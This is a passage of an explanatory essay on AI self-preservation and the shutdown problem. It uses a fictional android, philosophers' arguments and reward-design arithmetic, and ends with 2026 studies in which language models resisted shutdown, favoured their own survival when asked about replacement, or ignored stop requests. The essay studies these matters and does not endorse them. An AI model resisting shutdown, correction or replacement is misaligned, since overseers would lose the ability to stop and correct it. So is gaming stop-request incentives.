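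One android with one goal can't demonstrate convergence, which is a claim about agents that want different things. The series also has Friend, a moneymaking artificial intelligence that would want to survive in order to make money, whereas Mr. Gordons prints money as a means of survival. If both guarded themselves and got rid of their enemies, they would be a small fictional example of convergence. But no available description of the novels shows Friend protecting itself for the sake of profit, so the example remains hypothetical.

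### Accepting a replacement

Friend would also have a reason to step aside for a more profitable program, which Mr. Gordons would never do. For example, suppose a machine's only goal is to get a space probe to its destination. The probe has a 90 percent chance of arriving if the machine keeps running, 95 percent if engineers replace it with a better machine, and zero if they switch it off without replacing it.

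This machine will resist a plain shutdown, which would take away the whole 90 percent. But it will accept the replacement, and it might even help the engineers install it. A machine whose only goal is to keep running would refuse both, because either one would stop it and it gives no weight to the probe.

The delivery machine will agree to be switched off only if it is about 94.7 percent sure that its replacement is coming. If it sees a 10 percent chance that a budget cut will cancel the new machine after the engineers have switched off the old one, the probe's chance of arriving falls to 85.5 percent, and the machine will resist. The replacement must also want to deliver the probe, so the machine cares more about preserving the goal than about preserving itself.

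Engineers who met resistance therefore couldn't tell at once which sort of machine they had. They could find out by installing and testing the new machine before touching the old one, because the delivery machine would then stop resisting while Mr. Gordons would continue.

Once the probe has arrived, the delivery machine also has little reason to keep running, except perhaps to confirm the arrival. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and then checks them over and over, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has nothing else to do. Mr. Gordons always has a reason to keep running, because his task never ends.

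It is less clear what would count as replacing Mr. Gordons. Bostrom suggests that software that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular body, and that survival for such agents may largely mean that their goals continue. Mr. Gordons has rebuilt himself from what a rocket engine left of him, so he can hardly be attached to his original parts. If a copy of his program would count as him, he should have hidden copies all over the world in 1975, and Remo and Chiun would have had to find every one. If it wouldn't, a copy would be about the worst enemy he could make, an android as capable as he is and interested only in its own survival. That would be a good reason not to make one, although he may simply never have thought of it.

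### The truce again

The difference between the two kinds of goal doesn't explain why Mr. Gordons refused to share the earth with Chiun. Suppose that accepting the truce and leaving Remo and Chiun alone carries a 1 percent risk of destruction, while attacking them carries a 5 percent risk. A machine that cares only about survival should accept. Killing the two men has no value to him beyond the danger it removes, and the 1 percent already includes the chance that they will come after him later.

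But both figures have to cover the same period. If the 1 percent risk returns every year and one successful attack would end the danger for good, the truce becomes the riskier choice in its sixth year.

But Mr. Gordons is not good at killing Remo and Chiun. If he needs ten attempts and each carries a 5 percent risk of his own destruction, his total risk is about 40 percent. A truce with a yearly risk of 1 percent would take about fifty years to reach the same total.

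He was probably wrong to refuse on the spot, whichever figures are right. He would have lost very little by accepting, since he could have spent some quiet years improving his chances and attacked later if it still seemed worthwhile.

Chiun would have had little reason to believe him, but Bostrom describes a way around this. An agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Mr. Gordons could have had the truce written into his program and invited Smith to send somebody to read it. Survival would no longer have been his only final goal, but he might well have lived longer.

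Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, mentions that an agent could deter its enemies by making itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and letting them know. This would give a machine that cares about survival a reason to acquire the desire for revenge that a blurb for *Sole Survivor* attributes to Mr. Gordons. But the threat works only if the enemies hear about it in advance, and Mr. Gordons spends most of that novel hiding from his enemies.

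### Do random goals favour survival?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow from rationality alone. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. In his model, every possible outcome gets a random score for how well it satisfies her. No outcome scores higher than another on average, and knowing one score reveals nothing about the rest. For any two actions, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only options are to stay on or to let somebody switch her off, her desires are as likely to favour a world without her as a world with her.

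Gallow does find that Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. If the scores she gives the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three are available only if she keeps her desires, so she keeps them two times out of three. For similar reasons, she leans towards actions that leave her more choices later.

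Gallow has a counterexample to the idea that this gives Sia a reason to stay alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives roulette, she faces the same choice again. In a game of at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she will probably start with roulette.

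A defender of Bostrom can reply that these models leave out the thousands of things a machine can go on to do only if it stays on. If staying on leads to a choice among nine outcomes and switching off leads to only one, the same arithmetic favours staying on nine times out of ten. This result does not arise in the roulette game because the only way to get more choices there is to accept danger, and few real shutdowns are like that. Gallow accepts that his results depend on which decision he models, so much of the disagreement is about the decisions that real machines will face.

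Gallow also argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing, and this point is harder to answer. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because he would rather have the time. Mr. Gordons would likewise be safer if he were more creative, but every artist he kills gives Smith another reason to send Remo after him.

### Goals with conditions

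Engineers don't choose goals at random, and they can attach conditions to them. Carlton could have told her android to survive unless she ordered him to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates this with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it once he asks. Similarly, a machine could want to deliver its probe and still prefer to stop if somebody asked. Thorstad adds that a machine that cares about people can also treat a request to stop as evidence that carrying on may do serious harm.

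Such conditions are harder to write than they look. Suppose the delivery machine scores 100 points for delivering a probe and nothing for failing, and has a 90 percent chance of success, so carrying on is worth 90 points on average. Its designers add a rule that it scores 50 points if it obeys a request to stop and nothing if it ignores one. The machine will now stop when asked, but it scores more on average if nobody asks, so it has an incentive to avoid hearing requests. If the designers raise the reward for obeying to 100 points, stopping is worth more than carrying on, so the machine has an incentive to provoke a request. Only a reward of exactly 90 points removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the probe's chance of delivery changes.

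Defenders of the original argument can also argue that the condition might not hold, because a machine might not care enough about people's wishes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that it would be hard to train machines to dislike tampering with their own off switches. Thorstad thinks this falls well short of showing that a machine would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop, just as his dog's failure to always do what he wants doesn't mean the dog will eat him.

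Thorstad is right that "survival is useful" doesn't imply "the machine will fight us" without a further claim about the machine's other goals. Omohundro's phrase about counteracting the drives already allows for this, so the dispute is about how hard it is to build a lasting condition on survival. Mr. Gordons can't help settle it, because Carlton's instruction to survive at all costs contains no condition and leaves little room for one.

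### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently tested whether language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, resist shutdown, and most of the results look more like the delivery machine than like Mr. Gordons. In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team found that clearer instructions removed the resistance entirely in three models, even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that those models had been trying to finish the task, with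 no strong wish to survive. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran a test that involved no unfinished task. They asked 23 models whether a better system should replace an existing one, casting each model once as the existing system and once as the candidate. Depending on the model, the answers favoured its assigned role in 3.5 to 77.7 percent of cases, which could reflect a preference for survival or just a willingness to play the part. The bias shrank when the researchers presented the successor as a continuation of the same model. In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming work in 63,000 trials. Across seven models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent on three sets of tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7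 percent, which rose to 47.5 percent when the model had no way to check who had sent the request. Some of the models that carried on cited unfinished work, and others doubted that the request was genuine.
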